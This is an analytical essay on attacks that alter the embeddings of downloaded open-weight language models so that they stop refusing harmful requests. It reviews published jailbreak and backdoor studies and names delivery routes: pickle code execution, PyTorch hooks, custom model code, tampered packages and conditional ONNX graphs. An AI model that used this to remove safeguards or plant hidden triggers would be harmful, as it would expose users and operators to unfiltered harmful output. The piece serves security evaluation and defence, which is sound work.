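# How an attacker could alter the embeddings of a downloaded language model, and how much access that takes compared with prompt injection

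## From text to embeddings, and the files that control each step

A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The language model looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A stack of transformer layers, the decoder layers, then uses these embeddings to predict the next token. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Its tokenizer, embeddings and decoder layers come in a folder of files, usually from a public hub such as Hugging Face.

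*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describe how a dishonest publisher could exploit the middle step. The researchers, some of whom worked on both papers, altered embeddings after the lookup and before the first decoder layer. They report that models which normally refuse harmful requests then answered them, although the weights and the user's text stayed the same. How much this should worry an operator (the person or organisation that runs a model and offers it to users) depends on what an attacker must control to alter the embeddings, and on whether the same attacker could do as much through prompt injection, meaning text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator.

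### One short prompt

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models, is a convenient example because so much of the research uses it. Hugging Face's documentation page *Llama 2* shows the Llama tokenizer converting the sentence "Hello this is a test" into six numbers: 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263 and 1243. The 1 marks the start of the sequence. Each of the five words has its own token, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into two or more. Each number is a position in a fixed list called the vocabulary, so tokens 445 and 446 need not be related.

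The model then replaces each number with a vector:

e_i = E[x_i]

Here x_i is the number of the i-th token, E is the embedding table, and e_i is the row the model fetches from it. The table is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. For "Hello", the model fetches row 15,043 (counting from zero) and does no further calculation at this point. A given token gets the same row in every prompt. The decoder layers add context later, when they combine information from different positions.

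The configuration file sets the size of the embedding table. A third-party copy of this file for the chat version of the model, Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, lists a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions, so the table holds 32,000 × 4,096 = 131,072,000 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 262 megabytes, or about 2% of the model's 13.5 gigabytes of weights.

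The same file records that the input and output tables are not tied. Llama 2 has a second matrix, the same size as E, that turns the last layer's result into a score for each token, and editing E does not change it. In a model with tied tables, the same matrix is used for both, so editing a token's embedding also changes how likely the model is to produce that token.

The six tokens of the example become six vectors, or 24,576 numbers, which go into the first of 32 decoder layers. After the last layer, the model computes 32,000 scores, converts them into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the sequence. It then looks up that token's embedding in E and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Changing one row of E therefore changes the model's input wherever that row's token appears, whether the user or the model wrote it.

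The decoder layers receive vectors and no record of the tokens behind them. Nothing in the standard design checks that an incoming vector is a row of E. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run such models, has a documented option that lets a caller skip the lookup and pass in a sequence of vectors instead of token numbers.

### How much of the input space text can reach

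Someone who can only type chooses one of the table's 32,000 rows at each position, which amounts to about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97). Setting the vector freely means choosing 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,536 bits. Over the five words of the example, that is about 75 bits for typing and 327,680 for setting the vectors. Each extra bit doubles the number of options, so the difference is far larger than the ratio of bits suggests. At each position, typing can produce only 32,000 of the roughly 2^65,536 possible vectors.

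*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to think that the decoder layers can produce more than noise from vectors in that space that are not in the table. To study compression, the researchers kept each model's weights fixed, placed one vector in front of a text, and adjusted that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors also have 4,096 dimensions, one vector was enough to reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with 99% accuracy. For strings of random words, where knowledge of English is little help, the maximum was 792 tokens.

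The vector's usable capacity is much smaller than its nominal 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For passages from books, the reduction averaged about 4,900 bits, which is 7% of the nominal capacity but still hundreds of times what one token can carry. They did not test Llama 2 or try to defeat refusals, though they mention altering the behaviour of aligned models as a possible misuse.

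The calculation supports the claim that control of the vectors allows inputs that no text can produce. Its figures don't measure harm, because a writer limited to 15 bits per position can use more positions, and a damaging instruction may need only a dozen words. Almost all the inputs used to train a model, including any used to teach it to refuse, are built from rows of the embedding table. Yuan and colleagues start from the same observation, that tokens are sparse points with wide gaps between them and that small moves into those gaps can change the output considerably.

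### What a model repository contains

A model repository is the folder that a hub distributes as one model. Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-instruct*, a third-party upload of the 7B model, is fairly typical at 27 gigabytes. Nearly all of that is weights, in two sets of files of identical size, one in the safetensors format and the other in the older pickle format. The files that determine how the weights are used are tiny by comparison, such as the 656-byte configuration file.

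| Part of the repository | What it holds | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (.safetensors or .bin) | The embedding table and the parameters of every decoder layer | E, and everything the model does after the lookup |
| config.json | Architecture, vocabulary size, vector length, number of layers | Which program the loader builds, and the shape of E |
| Tokenizer files | The vocabulary, the rules for splitting text, the special tokens | Which number x_i each piece of text receives |
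| Chat template | A small program that arranges the conversation | Which text reaches the tokenizer around the user's words |
| generation_config.json | Default settings for producing output | How the model picks tokens from its scores |
| Python files (optional) | The publisher's own code for the model | Potentially any step, including e_i after the lookup |

The chat template, the least familiar of these files, marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins. The model needs these markers because it works on one continuous sequence and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as a program, usually written in the templating language Jinja2, that runs on every call and can contain conditions and loops. As the title indicates, an attacker can use this program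 as a backdoor.

Many people never see these parts as separate files because GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, packs the weights, tokenizer settings and template into one file. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct templates.

Publishers include Python files when they want something that the standard library lacks. One Hugging Face repository, for example, has its own Python definition of the Llama configuration. If the loader runs such a file, the publisher's code can do anything the rest of the program can do.

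In the equation e_i = E[x_i], an attacker who changes the tokenizer or the template changes the token numbers x_i, and one who edits the weights file can change the table E. Changing e_i while leaving both intact requires something that acts after the lookup, and ordinary weights and tokenizer data cannot do that by themselves.

### Why one weights format can run code

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows in order to rebuild the saved object. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, one kind of instruction fetches a named function from a Python module, and another calls that function. A pickle file cannot contain new functions, but it can fetch Python's built-in function for running a string as a program and pass it any string. In Hugging Face's harmless demonstration, the altered file printed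 a message and then delivered the original data as usual, so the load may look normal to a victim.

Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls pickle files "inherently unsafe" and adds that most model file formats still use them. A loader can limit the danger by permitting only functions from an approved list, as Trail of Bits' tool does. Whether a pickle file runs hostile code therefore depends on both the file and the loader.

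A safetensors file contains no instructions, so the program that reads it copies the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file. According to Hugging Face's format description, the file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header as plain structured text and then the numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* also notes a limit of 100 megabytes on the header, so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the machine's memory.

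EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an external audit of this design found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. The auditors did find missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed the problem.

The "safe" in safetensors means that loading the weights runs no code. The format doesn't check that the weights are the ones the original developer released, so a valid safetensors file with an altered embedding table loads normally. It also doesn't protect the other files in the folder, so a repository with unaltered weights can still include Python code or a modified template. If a repository offers weights in both formats, as the Llama upload does, the protection depends on which set the loader opens.

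### Who attacks, and with what access

Security researchers set out such assumptions in a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access they have, whom they target and what they want to achieve. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without one, because almost any attack succeeds if the attacker starts with enough control. Four kinds of access matter here.

The weakest level of access is text access, which means the attacker can put words where the model will read them, such as in a chat window, an email or a web page. This attacker can influence x_i but can only select existing rows of the embedding table. File access means the attacker can write a file that the victim will load as part of the model. Fogel and colleagues assume only file access, since their attacker just needs to publish on a platform from which victims download. Code execution means the attacker's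 program runs in the process that loads or serves the model. Serving access means the attacker can change a running model server or send it inputs other than text, such as ready-made vectors.

One kind of access can lead to another. An attacker with file access can execute code by supplying a malicious pickle file that the loader runs, but a safetensors file doesn't allow this. Code execution generally gives the attacker the most access, because their program can read prompts, alter weights in memory and use anything else the process has permission to use.

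Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that their attacker needs no access to the model's parameters, weights or training data, but they also assume that the attacker can inject code that intercepts the embeddings before the first decoder layer. This requires code execution, which would usually also let the attacker read or change the weights, even if the attack doesn't need them.

The "to what end" part of a threat model also distinguishes two attacks that people often confuse. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer meant the model to withhold. Prompt injection is an attack on the user or the operator by a third party, who might, for example, send an email containing instructions that lead an assistant to forward private files. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, objected to people using it to mean jailbreaking. His definition, as reproduced in maxime.sh's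 *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs user input as a command.

The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" have no settled usage. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references, OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This grouping has some logic because both attacks use crafted text. But the difference matters in practice to an operator, because a jailbreaker is a customer misusing the service, while an injection can make the service harm a customer who did nothing wrong.

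Embedding manipulation, as the 2025 papers describe it, has a similar result to a jailbreak but requires different access. Yuan and colleagues write that a jailbreak gets past a model's refusals from within the prompt, whereas their tampered model deactivates them. Their success rates measure how often the model gave harmful answers, so they cannot be compared directly with rates for prompt injection, which measure how often a model carried out a stranger's instruction.

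## What the published embedding attacks showed, and whom they would harm

In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues studied an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer and can read or change anything inside it. The researchers left the weights unchanged, attached extra vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request, and adjusted those vectors until the model tended to begin its reply by agreeing to help. The vectors did not match any row of the embedding table. The person who alters the vectors also types the request and reads the answer, so this attacker doesn't need to deceive anyone.

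The attack got a harmful answer to every test request from every model tested. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the models ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Two of the smaller models had undergone circuit breaking, extra training that had cut the success rate of nearly all earlier attacks to almost zero. The attack took one to two seconds of computing on average, while the fastest text-based attack in the comparison took more than three minutes.

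Schwinn and colleagues defined success generously. They checked the model's output 20 times for each request and counted a success if any output was harmful. In an earlier preprint of theirs, which used different models and a cruder scoring method, repeated attempts raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%. The generous definition is fair for someone attacking their own copy, who can try 20 times and keep the best answer.

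A harder test used one fixed set of vectors for all requests. The researchers fitted the vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tested them on the other half. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests with Llama 2, and on 97.5% and 96.25% with the two circuit-breaking models. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2, training it further on new examples so that it would stop refusing. The fine-tuned model answered 88.8% of the unseen requests.

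A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The answers were at least as fluent as the models' normal output, but fluent instructions can still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that most research on such attacks shares it.

They also used the method to recover information that a model was supposed to have forgotten. Llama 2 correctly answered 34.5% of a set of questions about Harry Potter, and a version trained to forget the books answered 3.6%. With altered embeddings, the second model answered 30.9%. But much of that recovery may come from repeated attempts. When the researchers left the embeddings unchanged and sampled 100 answers to each question, the second model gave the right answer at least once for 27.8% of the questions.

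Two further experiments tested whether the attack could be converted into text prompts. Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest row of the embedding table did not produce a working prompt. However, the attacked Llama 2 wrote jailbreak prompts, which it normally refuses to do. The researchers generated 200 of these for each unseen request and reached a success rate of 43.6%. Someone with full access to one copy can therefore produce attacks that need only text access, although these are less reliable.

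### Refusal, harmful answer, loss of meaning

The two attacks of 2025 change the embeddings of the user's words instead of adding vectors. ETTA, by Zhang and colleagues, alters the embeddings of words that it classifies as toxic. It reduces a component that the researchers associate with refusal and is meant to preserve the rest. SEP, by Yuan and colleagues, picks out the most dangerous word in a request and changes one of the thousands of numbers in the embedding of each of that word's tokens.

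For SEP, the researchers first tried changes of increasing size on ten harmful requests to Llama 2. They sorted the responses into six types, which fell into three zones:

- With no change or a small one, the model refused as usual.
- With a larger change, it sometimes gave the harmful answer. Other responses in this zone stayed on the topic but lost the point of the request. Asked how to blackmail someone with a faked video, for instance, the model explained how to make such videos and left out the blackmail.
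- With a still larger change, it lost the meaning. It took "torture" for "turtle", or repeated fragments of text without end.

Yuan and colleagues describe this progression as linear and predictable. The order of the zones does seem regular, but harmful answers are scattered among useless ones in the middle zone, so an attacker who knows where it begins still can't tell which change will work. Zhang and colleagues found the same order, though the two teams overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation. When their attack went too far on a request about making a bomb, the model interpreted "bomb" as "Bombay" and wrote about Bombay Sapphire gin.

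Both papers suggest that the middle zone exists because one part of an embedding signals harm and another carries the meaning, so an attacker can weaken the signal before the meaning is lost. To support this, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 words that made Llama 2 refuse with 50 that did not, each placed in the same sentence. The embeddings of the two groups formed fairly distinct clusters, and a flat boundary in a 50-dimensional version of the data separated them with 97.5% accuracy.

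The accuracy figure is weak evidence unless it was measured on words not used to fit the boundary, because a flat boundary in 50 dimensions can perfectly separate 100 randomly labeled points more than half the time. The clusters are better evidence because the researchers found them in three dimensions without using the labels. But the first list consists of words like "murder" and "malware", while the second is full of words like "gratitude", "wisdom" and "friendship", so the clusters may reflect subject matter as much as anything to do with refusal.

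SEP's results also allow a simpler explanation. Almost any disturbance of the right size may make a word harder for the model to recognise as dangerous, while the rest of the sentence still makes the request clear. Changes to many different dimensions had similar effects, which would be surprising if a few specific dimensions carried the signal. Which explanation is right matters to anyone designing a defence, but less to an operator, since the attack works in the laboratory either way.

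### What ETTA achieved, and what it damaged

Zhang and colleagues tested ETTA on five models using AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge, gave it the top score of 10, which is a stricter standard for a single answer than many papers use. They then used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to measure how the alteration affected the models' general ability.

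| Model | Attack success rate | MMLU score, original | MMLU score, altered | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87.88% | 68.10 | 61.79 | 6.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.81% | 57.59 | 50.51 | 7.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.73% | 68.09 | 63.15 | 4.94 |
| Vicuna-13B | 88.46% | 78.19 | 72.71 | 5.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.19% | 72.01 | 56.95 | 15.06 |
| Average | 88.61% | 68.80 | 61.02 | 7.77 |

Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of ability modest, but an operator who ran MMLU on the altered Gemma-2 would almost certainly notice the 15-point drop, which is about a fifth of the model's score. The 5-point drop on Qwen2.5 is easier to overlook, because differences in how people run a benchmark can change scores by that much. The operator could detect it by testing the original and the downloaded copy in the same way.

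The loss also suggests that the attack is less selective than the threat model assumes, in which the alteration acts only on chosen inputs. In the test, it changed an average of 3.2% of the tokens in ordinary benchmark questions, presumably because questions about law, medicine or history contain words that resemble those on the toxic list. An attacker could restrict the alteration to fewer inputs and damage the model less, but it would then unlock fewer harmful requests. It may not be possible to reach the 88.61% without lowering benchmark scores.

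ETTA's success rate also depended on how many attempts it was allowed at each request. GPT-4o read the answer to each attempt and guided the next one. The success rate was 60.96% with a limit of 20 attempts and reached the headline 88.61% with a limit of 50. The paper also states that about 78% of cases succeeded in fewer than ten iterations, which is not fully consistent with the 60.96% figure. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a small model run locally, the average success rate fell to 66.08%. Results also varied by 12.4% depending on the random numbers used to prepare the attack.

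Three existing defences reduced the attack's success rate. Extra safety training with 300 added safety examples lowered it to 77.39%. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and compares the results, lowered it to 60.15%. The most effective defence, a specially optimised piece of text placed before the user's prompt, lowered it to 49.08%. It is a little surprising that a text defence worked best against an attack on vectors. The reason may be that the attack changes only a few words of the input, so the model still receives the defensive text intact.

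### How SEP reached 96%

Yuan and colleagues tested six models on 150 requests, 100 from the JailbreakBench collection and 50 from HarmBench. Their headline result of 96.43% applies at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score, and at 1 it samples according to its computed probabilities.

| Model | Success at temperature 1 | Success at temperature 0 | Success after safety fine-tuning | Average attempts per request at temperature 1 |
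|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.00% | 86.99% | 97.33% | 16.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.32% | 62.33% | 45.33% | 12.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.97% | 71.68% | 52.67% | 36.14 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.32% | 89.29% | 96.00% | 8.17 |
| Gemma-7B | 82.67% | 62.14% | 73.33% | 166.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.32% | 93.88% | 98.67% | 9.62 |
| Average | 96.43% | 77.72% | 77.22% | 41.68 |

A request counted as a success if at least one attempt worked, and the average request took almost 42 attempts. Some of the successes at temperature 1 may therefore owe more to repetition than to the altered embedding. If an unaltered model had a 1% chance on each attempt of giving an answer the classifiers would accept as harmful, it would give at least one such answer in 42 independent attempts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴² ≈ 0.34). The 1% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much lower. The paper doesn't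 include a control that puts each request to the unaltered model the same number of times.

Some evidence suggests that chance played a part. For Llama-3.1, the average change that worked was about 23 times smaller at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, and for Vicuna it was almost 100 times smaller. Yuan and colleagues attribute the higher success at temperature 1 to the greater randomness of the output. The classifiers are another source of error. The same classifiers determined when the search stopped and produced the final score, and the researchers found that two of them sometimes classified the same output differently, for example tips for manipulating slot machines.

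At temperature 0, the average success rate was still high, at 77.72%. Repeating an identical input at this setting gives no new chance of success, so this average is the better estimate of what the altered embeddings do, although the search still made about 106 attempts per request. At the models' default temperatures, between 0.6 and 0.9, the average was 94.72%, which is closer to what a user of a typical chat service would encounter.

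SEP averaged 97.33% against SmoothLLM, which is consistent with the claim in the paper's introduction that it stayed above 90% against strengthened models. The claim does not hold for the safety fine-tuning in the table above, where SEP's rate fell by more than 45 points on both Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 but only a little on three of the other models. The fine-tuning used the same 300-example method as Zhang and colleagues, so a fairly small amount of extra training can make a large difference on some models and almost none on others.

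The abstract also claims that SEP preserves performance on harmless tasks, but the paper reports no benchmark that would test this. The claim is plausible for a change that touches only one word of a harmful request, but it still needs to be measured, given how ETTA affected MMLU scores. Rates such as 99.32% and 97.97% are a smaller sign of loose reporting. They cannot arise from 150 requests, so the researchers seem to have left some requests out for some models.

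Comparisons within the paper show that an attack's success rate depends heavily on who defines success. Yuan and colleagues ran the attack of Schwinn and colleagues on their own requests and judged the complete answers. The attack's average success rate was 56.89%, compared with the original 100%. Many answers began by agreeing and then went wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing and give examples in which the model promised to help and then refused. They report this particularly for models they consider good at understanding meaning, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

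### What the tests leave out

Neither 2025 paper measures the attack it warns about, in which a victim downloads an altered model and uses it. In SEP's threat model, the attacker finds working changes in advance and stores them with the model, to be used on matching requests. The experiments measured how often the search found a change that worked once. They don't show how often a stored change would work again, which is far from certain at temperature 1, or what would happen if a user phrased a request differently from the stored version.

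ETTA has a related difficulty, because its success rate depends on a judge that reads each answer and guides the next attempt. A model on a victim's machine would have to send its answers to an outside service, which an operator might notice, include its own judge, or do without one. Zhang and colleagues report that about 37% of cases succeeded without further adjustment. That figure is probably a better estimate for a shipped version without a judge than the 88.61% success rate, though the test wasn't designed to measure this.

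Delivery is also untested. Neither paper, including its appendices, reports uploading a repository with the attack code to a platform such as Hugging Face or running a platform's scanner on one. The claim that the attacks evade platform security is therefore based only on their design. They leave the weights and the prompt unchanged, so a check limited to those would find nothing, but a check of the added code might well find something.

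The age and size of the tested models also limit the conclusions. ETTA and SEP cover models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the newest of which dates from early 2025. The mechanism doesn't depend on small size, because all these models turn tokens into vectors in the same way, and Schwinn and colleagues succeeded with a model of 70 billion parameters. But the 2025 attacks had very uneven results even among small models, and some models recovered in the middle of an answer, which suggests that they can compensate for a disturbed input. The success rates shouldn't be applied to a current model without a new test.

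### Removing refusals without touching the embeddings

Anyone who has a model's weights can stop it refusing in simpler ways than altering its embeddings. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing how well models withstand tampering, describes removing safeguards as increasingly accessible and points to two methods that need little computing power. LoRA trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, while abliteration edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal. The framework exists because safeguards remain fragile once someone can change the model, despite the dozens of defences proposed in recent years.

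Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with a memory-saving variant of LoRA, and 50 training steps were enough for it to answer 88.8% of unseen harmful requests. Their embedding attack took even less computation, but the fine-tuned model is more practical to use because it is an ordinary set of weights that anyone can copy and run in standard software, without supplying special vectors with each request.

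Embedding manipulation therefore has a narrow advantage for someone who wants to distribute a model without refusals. The weights still match the developer's release, so a victim who checks only the weights will find no difference. But the attacker also has to get something into the victim's system that changes the embeddings after the lookup. If the victim never compares the weights, altered weights are simpler to produce and run no code when loaded from a safetensors file.

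### Whom the attack would harm

The attacker in Yuan and colleagues' work wants a model that answers harmful requests from its users and otherwise behaves normally. This is an odd kind of attack, since the users get what they asked for. Whether it harms anyone, and whom, depends on how the model is deployed.

Someone who downloads a model to misuse it controls the computer, the weights and the inputs, so they don't need a hidden alteration made by somebody else. The work of Schwinn's group describes this person's position accurately and shows that training a model to refuse does not stop a determined holder from using its abilities. The victims are the people harmed by what this person does with the answers. This threat is serious because, as *TamperBench* notes, developers of leading closed models have warned that their models may be reaching dangerous levels of capability, and the best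 open-weight models are only several months behind. But it is a problem for those who decide whether to release weights, since an operator who downloads a model cannot stop other people from misusing their own copies. Embedding manipulation also adds little to what fine-tuning already allows.

If a company relies on refusals to protect the public and unknowingly runs an altered model, its users might obtain answers that the original would have withheld. The company could face legal trouble and damage to its reputation, and the misuse could harm third parties. The most direct victims may be the users themselves, such as someone in a crisis who asks about methods of self-harm or a teenager who asks how to obtain drugs.

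It is less clear how much the attack adds to this operator's risk. Refusals were weak protection in the models tested. In SEP's comparison, a text-only jailbreak succeeded on 86.87% of requests on average, so a motivated user could already get most of the same answers. The alteration matters more for users who wouldn't try a jailbreak, including the vulnerable ones. An operator may also have a filter that checks the model's answers before users see them, and Zhang and colleagues state that ETTA does not get around such filters.

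The attacker's motive is hard to see here as well, since a person who wants harmful answers can run their own copy of the model. Tampering with someone else's service makes sense mainly as sabotage or to embarrass the company. An operator who tries a few dozen harmful requests before launch will probably notice if the altered model answers them in general. A model altered to answer only a handful of exact requests may pass that test, but few members of the public will ever type them.

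A more conventional victim would be a user who asks an innocent question containing an attacker's hidden trigger, a word or phrase that causes the model to give a false answer, a malicious link or insecure code. The 2025 attacks provide part of what this would require, because both allow an alteration to act only when the input meets a condition. However, the papers tested whether the altered models would answer harmful requests, and neither tried to make a model give a chosen false answer to a harmless question.

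Two sets of experiments suggest that altered embeddings could make a model tell a particular lie, if the attacker has enough control over the vectors. Kuratov and colleagues, in their compression experiments, used a single optimised vector to make a model reproduce a long passage, and Schwinn's group induced the opening words of a response. SEP's simple change to one number is much less suited to this. When it altered what a model understood, it changed "torture" to "turtles", and an attacker with a particular lie in mind would need better control than that. The threat is therefore technically plausible, but its likelihood can't be estimated from a success rate for removing refusals.

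For a company whose model acts as an agent, with tools that let it read email, change records or run programs, the main concern is that the model will take a harmful action. Refusals give only partial protection, because forwarding a document or changing a bank account number is a normal office task, and whether it is harmful depends on who wanted it done. An unaltered model might therefore carry out such a request, just as a model that never refuses would.

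Removing refusals could still make things worse for this company if an attacker's instructions reached the agent by another route, such as an email, and the original model would have refused them as malicious. None of the three papers tests a model with tools or measures its actions, so the size of this effect is unknown. An attacker who can run code in the process that serves the model can also use the agent's passwords or tools directly, if that process holds the passwords or can call the tools. Altering the embeddings would then make sense mainly if the attacker wanted the action to look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

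### The same attacks as a way of testing models

These methods may be more useful to testers than to attackers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that tests based only on prompts don't fully show what a model can do. If testers ask for dangerous information and don't get it, the model may lack the information, or they may not have found the right prompt. Changing the model's weights or internal vectors is a more forceful way to find out which.

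Testing open-weight models with tampering attacks makes sense because real attackers can make the same changes. The paper also argues, less obviously, that such tests are useful for closed models. It reports a range of attacks on models protected by safety training or by attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out text-based attacks. A tester who chooses the right tampering attacks could therefore use them to estimate how a model will fare against prompts that nobody has written yet.

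Several features that weaken the 2025 papers as evidence of a threat don't matter when the attacks are used to test a model. The tester has legitimate access to the whole model, so nobody needs to show how to deliver the attack in secret. It is also sensible to count an attack as successful if one of 20 or 40 attempts works, because the tester wants to learn what the model can produce in the worst case. In the Harry Potter experiment, for example, a developer who looked only at the drop from 34.5% to 3.6% would conclude that the training had removed the knowledge, when most of it was still there.

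Correctness matters more in testing than in the attack papers. An altered model that confidently describes a dangerous procedure has not refused, but it may have invented the description, so a test of dangerous capability must also check whether the description is correct. *TamperBench* partly addresses this by measuring general ability alongside harmfulness, which at least shows when tampering has left a model that answers harmful requests but is less competent.

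## Changing the embedding step with code or a computation graph

In all these experiments, the researchers altered the vectors on their own machines. On a victim's machine, a program has to alter them while the model runs, because a prompt's embeddings don't exist until the prompt arrives. Yuan and colleagues call this altering the model's "execution flow", the sequence of steps the computer follows from prompt to answer. The model still looks up the embeddings in the original table, and an added step then changes the result.

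SEP makes this change with a hook, a function that is attached to a layer and can read or change its output. Hooks are an ordinary feature of PyTorch, the library on which much of the software for running open-weight models is built. One PyTorch function, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, attaches a hook to every layer at once, though according to its documentation it is only for debugging and profiling. Each time a layer runs, PyTorch calls the hook with the layer, its input and its output. If the hook returns a different output, the model uses that instead.

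The embedding layer takes a list of token numbers and returns a list of vectors, so a hook there can check exactly which words a prompt contains and change the vectors for only some of those words.

### A change with a condition

Zhang and colleagues define the altered embedding step in their ETTA paper as follows:

altered embedding = φ(x) + δ(x) if condition C(x) holds, otherwise φ(x)

Here x is the sequence of tokens, and φ(x) is the normal result of the lookup, such as the 24,576 numbers for "Hello this is a test" in Llama 2.

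The change, δ(x), has the same shape as φ(x), but most of its entries can be zero. If a dangerous word takes up two tokens of a six-token prompt, SEP changes two of the 24,576 numbers. The x in δ(x) means the change can differ from one request to the next.

C(x) checks whether the input meets a condition. If it doesn't, the decoder layers receive the same vectors as in the original model, so the output is also the same, apart from the usual randomness. An operator could run thousands of tests without detecting the change if none of them meets the condition. If the attacker makes the condition narrow, it will rarely be met, but a broad condition affects ordinary text, which is probably why ETTA lowered scores on MMLU.

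SEP calculates its changes before the attacker releases the model. It stores them in a fixed list of which tokens to alter and how, and the hook applies a change only when a user's prompt matches its entry, so SEP acts only on requests that the attacker anticipated. A looser match would cover more prompts, but it would apply a change found for one sentence to a different one, with uncertain results. ETTA calculates the change from the words in the prompt, so it can respond to requests that nobody anticipated, though it still has to find how large a change each one needs.

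Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees only vectors and does not know which requests they represent. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a condition on x, and it is unnecessary because a hook on the embedding layer receives the token numbers.

### How the code comes to run

A repository with only safetensors weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer gives an attacker no way to attach a hook, so the attacker has to get code onto the machine by some other route. Hugging Face's Transformers library has its own code for each common architecture, including Llama, and loads the numbers from the weights file into it. Hugging Face's *Loading models* states that the library loads the safetensors version if a repository offers both weight formats, as the Llama upload described earlier does.

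| Route | What has to happen | Where the altered code is |
|---|---|---|
| Custom model class | The user loads a repository and permits its code with trust_remote_code=True | Python files in the repository |
| Bundled script | The user runs a script that the publisher supplies for loading the model or chatting with it | The repository |
| Modified library | The user installs an altered package, perhaps as a dependency of another one | The installed software |
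| Serving process | Someone who controls the running server attaches the hook | The server's code or memory |

Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains how to publish a new kind of model with the code it needs. The configuration file names the publisher's Python class, which the loader downloads and runs. According to Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, a class built on the library's base class also inherits the standard functions for saving and loading. An altered Llama class could therefore load with the same command as the genuine one, apart from the setting that allows the publisher's code to run.

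That setting is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises users to turn it on only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read. In practice, a model's need for the setting is a weak warning sign. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that models from Microsoft and Salesforce need it too, so users get used to switching it on. The warning is stronger for a common model such as Llama 2, which has no obvious need for custom code. If a repository with a copy of Llama 2 includes custom code, an operator should ask why.

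The trust setting does not protect against a modified library. Briglia and colleagues give the example of a package advertised as a faster version of a popular model. Once a developer installs it, the attacker's class is part of the machine's ordinary Python software, and models can load it without the developer being asked whether to trust it. An employee, an intruder or a hosting company with control of the serving process could also attach the same hook to a genuine download from Meta.

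### What "without modifying weights" leaves out

The attacks in the two 2025 papers need more access than altering the embedding table does, because attaching a hook takes code execution, while altering the table takes only file access. Both papers emphasise that their attacks leave the weights alone, which is true but doesn't mean the attacker needs less access.

PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "PyTorch models are programs". It also states that the risks in its section on safe use, which include running untrusted models, are not vulnerabilities in PyTorch. On this view, a repository whose code changes the embeddings is malicious software distributed with a model.

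The claim that the attacker needs no access to the weights also applies only to delivering the attack. To find the changes that SEP stores, the attacker first has to run a copy of the model many times. Yuan and colleagues write that altering embeddings "requires full parameter access", which is why they studied open models. Anyone can get this access by downloading an open-weight model, but an attacker can't prepare the attack on a closed model in the same way.

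### Graph files hold the condition without a separate program

Some file formats store the model's operations as well as its weights, so an attacker can change the embedding step without adding Python code. A common one is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file contains a graph that lists operations, such as looking up rows or multiplying matrices, and records which operations use each result. A general-purpose program, often ONNX Runtime, runs the graph. The format includes an operation that chooses between two branches, so the model file can contain a condition like C(x).

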